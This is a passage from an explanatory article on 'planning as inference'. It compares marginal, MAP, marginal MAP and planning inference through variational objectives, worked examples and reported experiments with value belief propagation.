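If the maximum came outside the sum, the person would have to decide about the umbrella before hearing the forecast. The forecast would then be useless, so it would not matter which station it came from.

### Planning as its own kind of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues used the variational approach to work out exactly how planning differs from the calculations that usually go by the name "planning as inference". They write each calculation as a search for the distribution q over states and actions that maximizes

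(energy part + entropy part) / λ

The energy part is the same for every kind of inference. It is the average, under q, of the logarithms of the true transition probabilities plus λ times the return, where λ acts as an inverse temperature. The entropy part rewards q for being spread out, and the kinds of inference differ only in which randomness they reward.

For planning, the entropy part covers the randomness of the next state, given the present state and action. It exactly offsets what the energy part charges for uncertain outcomes, so an action with two equally likely results isn't penalized for being unpredictable. The other kinds of inference each add or subtract something:

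| Kind of inference | What it looks for | Difference from planning |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The total over all trajectories | Adds a bonus for random later actions |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions, averaged over states | Subtracts a charge for actions that depend on the state |
| MAP | The single most probable trajectory | Subtracts a charge for unpredictable outcomes |

MAP stands for *maximum a posteriori*, which means most probable given the evidence.

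Marginal inference corresponds to conditioning with equal prior probabilities, and its bonus explains the runner's caution. The forest has two routes that can succeed and the ridge has one. Adding up the routes gives 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 for the forest and 1 for the ridge, so the runner chooses the ridge with probability 1 / 2.5 = 40%. Planning inference drops the bonus and compares 0.75 for the forest with 1 for the ridge.

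Dropping the bonus isn't enough for the driver. What Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call planning inference maximizes

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × return)]

which still favours gambles when λ is 1. As λ shrinks, the value of not paying approaches its true average. It is −0.69 at λ = 1, −3.80 at λ = 0.1 and −4.88 at λ = 0.01. Any change to the transition probabilities incurs a penalty equal to its divergence divided by λ, so in the limit q has to use the true ones. Levine freezes the transitions by decree, and here the freezing follows from letting λ go to zero.

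Under plain conditioning, the policy barely changes when λ is small, as happens when rewards are measured in hundreds of pounds. Planning inference avoids this problem because it picks the best action however small its advantage.

The same analysis connects the methods with a second constant, α, which sets the charge for departing from an equal choice among actions. The two constants control different errors:

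| λ | α | Method | Driver does not pay | Runner takes the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Plain conditioning | 57.6% | 40% |
| Near 0 | 1 | Levine's frozen transitions | 1.8% | 40% |
| 1 | Near 0 | Planning inference with a bonus for luck | 100% | 100% |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Maximizing the average return | 0% | 100% |

Lowering λ removes the reliance on luck, and lowering α removes the caution. Lowering α alone makes the driver's choice worse, because the driver then maximizes a score that favours the gamble.

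*Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (2022) had earlier separated two families of methods that the literature had not distinguished. One family works forward from causes to outcomes and goes back to Dayan and Hinton. The other works backward from outcomes to causes and includes Levine's work. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues report that the forward family is equivalent to marginal MAP and the backward family to marginal inference, so neither is exactly equivalent to planning.

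Planning researchers also use *determinization in hindsight*, which errs in the opposite direction from a fixed sequence. It draws all the chance events in advance, finds the best plan for each draw and averages the results. In the umbrella problem, the person would in effect know the weather itself before deciding. The driver would know whether the inspector was coming and would lose only 50p on average, which no real policy can achieve. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues point out that this technique can only overestimate the true value.

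### What happens as randomness grows

When transitions are deterministic, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same best value. An agent that knows what each action will do has nothing to react to, so a fixed sequence is as good as a policy. Marginal inference also leads to good choices in this case if every sequence of actions either certainly succeeds or certainly fails. This fits He and colleagues' result about random play.

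Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small problems to see what happens with more randomness. Each problem had four time steps, gave a reward only for reaching a particular state at the end, and was small enough to compute the exact answer for each kind of inference. The researchers compared these answers with those from their own approximate algorithm, *value belief propagation*, which estimates the planning answer by passing messages back and forth between the variables in a problem.

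With little randomness, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP chose better actions than value belief propagation. But when there was a lot of randomness, value belief propagation did better than every other kind of inference, even though it approximates the planning problem and some of the others gave exact answers to different problems.

Because the reward in these problems is all or nothing, λ doesn't affect which policy is best. The comparison therefore doesn't test the variance bonus that misleads the driver. It mostly measures how well each method accounts for what the agent will do later.

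A further test isolates this with an agent that must be at a goal location after seven time steps. A dial controls how much the agent's moves matter. At the highest setting, the agent can reach the goal in one move from any other location, but the right move depends on where it is. At the lowest setting, any move takes it to the goal. The reward for finishing at the goal is 1 with the dial at its highest setting and 0.33 otherwise.

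The planner based on value belief propagation left the dial alone, waited, and moved to the goal at the last step, earning a reward of 1. A planner based on marginal MAP spent its first five actions turning the dial down and earned 0.33. An agent using exact MAP averaged about 0.13.

The marginal MAP planner replanned at every step, so it could have reacted to its location at the end, but its plans never took this into account. This mistake is closely related to the runner's, since both agents choose an early action based on a wrong assumption about their later actions.

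The last test used 60 problems from a 2011 planning competition, ten in each of six domains. Only two domains had much randomness, and in those the new methods clearly beat the strongest existing planner, which approximates marginal MAP. They were competitive in the other four. None of the six domains was as random as the synthetic problems in which value belief propagation beat everything else, so the competition results support the theory only at lower levels of randomness.

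### What the repairs cost

Keeping the transition probabilities fixed adds almost no computation for an agent that already has a table of states and transition probabilities. Each backup still covers the same next states but averages over them differently. However, the agent can no longer hand the whole problem to standard inference software, because that software would change the transition probabilities.

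An agent without a model can still use Levine's objective by trying out policies in the real environment. It never needs to know the transition probabilities, because they cancel, and chance events occur at their true frequencies in real trials. This can take very many trials. If an agent instead learns its model only from successful trajectories, fixing the transition probabilities does not remove the optimism, because the learned probabilities are already optimistic.

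Solving backwards with ordinary inference software requires a separate run for each decision, but Shachter and Peot arranged the calculation so that one pass solves for every decision. Cooper's recursion avoids storing large tables but may solve the same subproblem many times. He estimated that storing the answers could, at best, cut the time for n yes-or-no decisions by a factor of about 2ⁿ, or roughly a thousand for ten decisions.

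The best policy can also be easier to find than the best fixed sequence. When a problem is given as a table of states, an exact backward calculation finds the best policy in time proportional to the size of the table and the number of steps. No efficient method is known for marginal MAP, even for these problems. Planning a fixed sequence when the agent could react may therefore take more computation and give a worse result.

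The main obstacle is the number of states. A situation described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states, and a backward calculation has to cover all of them. Value belief propagation avoids this when each fact depends directly on only a few others, but its messages may never converge, and the answer is approximate when they do.

Reinforcement learning is the usual alternative to exact dynamic programming. Exact dynamic programming needs known transition probabilities and updates every state and action in each sweep, while reinforcement learning updates only the states and actions it samples (Rawat 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). This makes larger problems manageable, but with weaker guarantees of reaching the best policy. In the survey's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally matched or beat the sampled methods where it was feasible.
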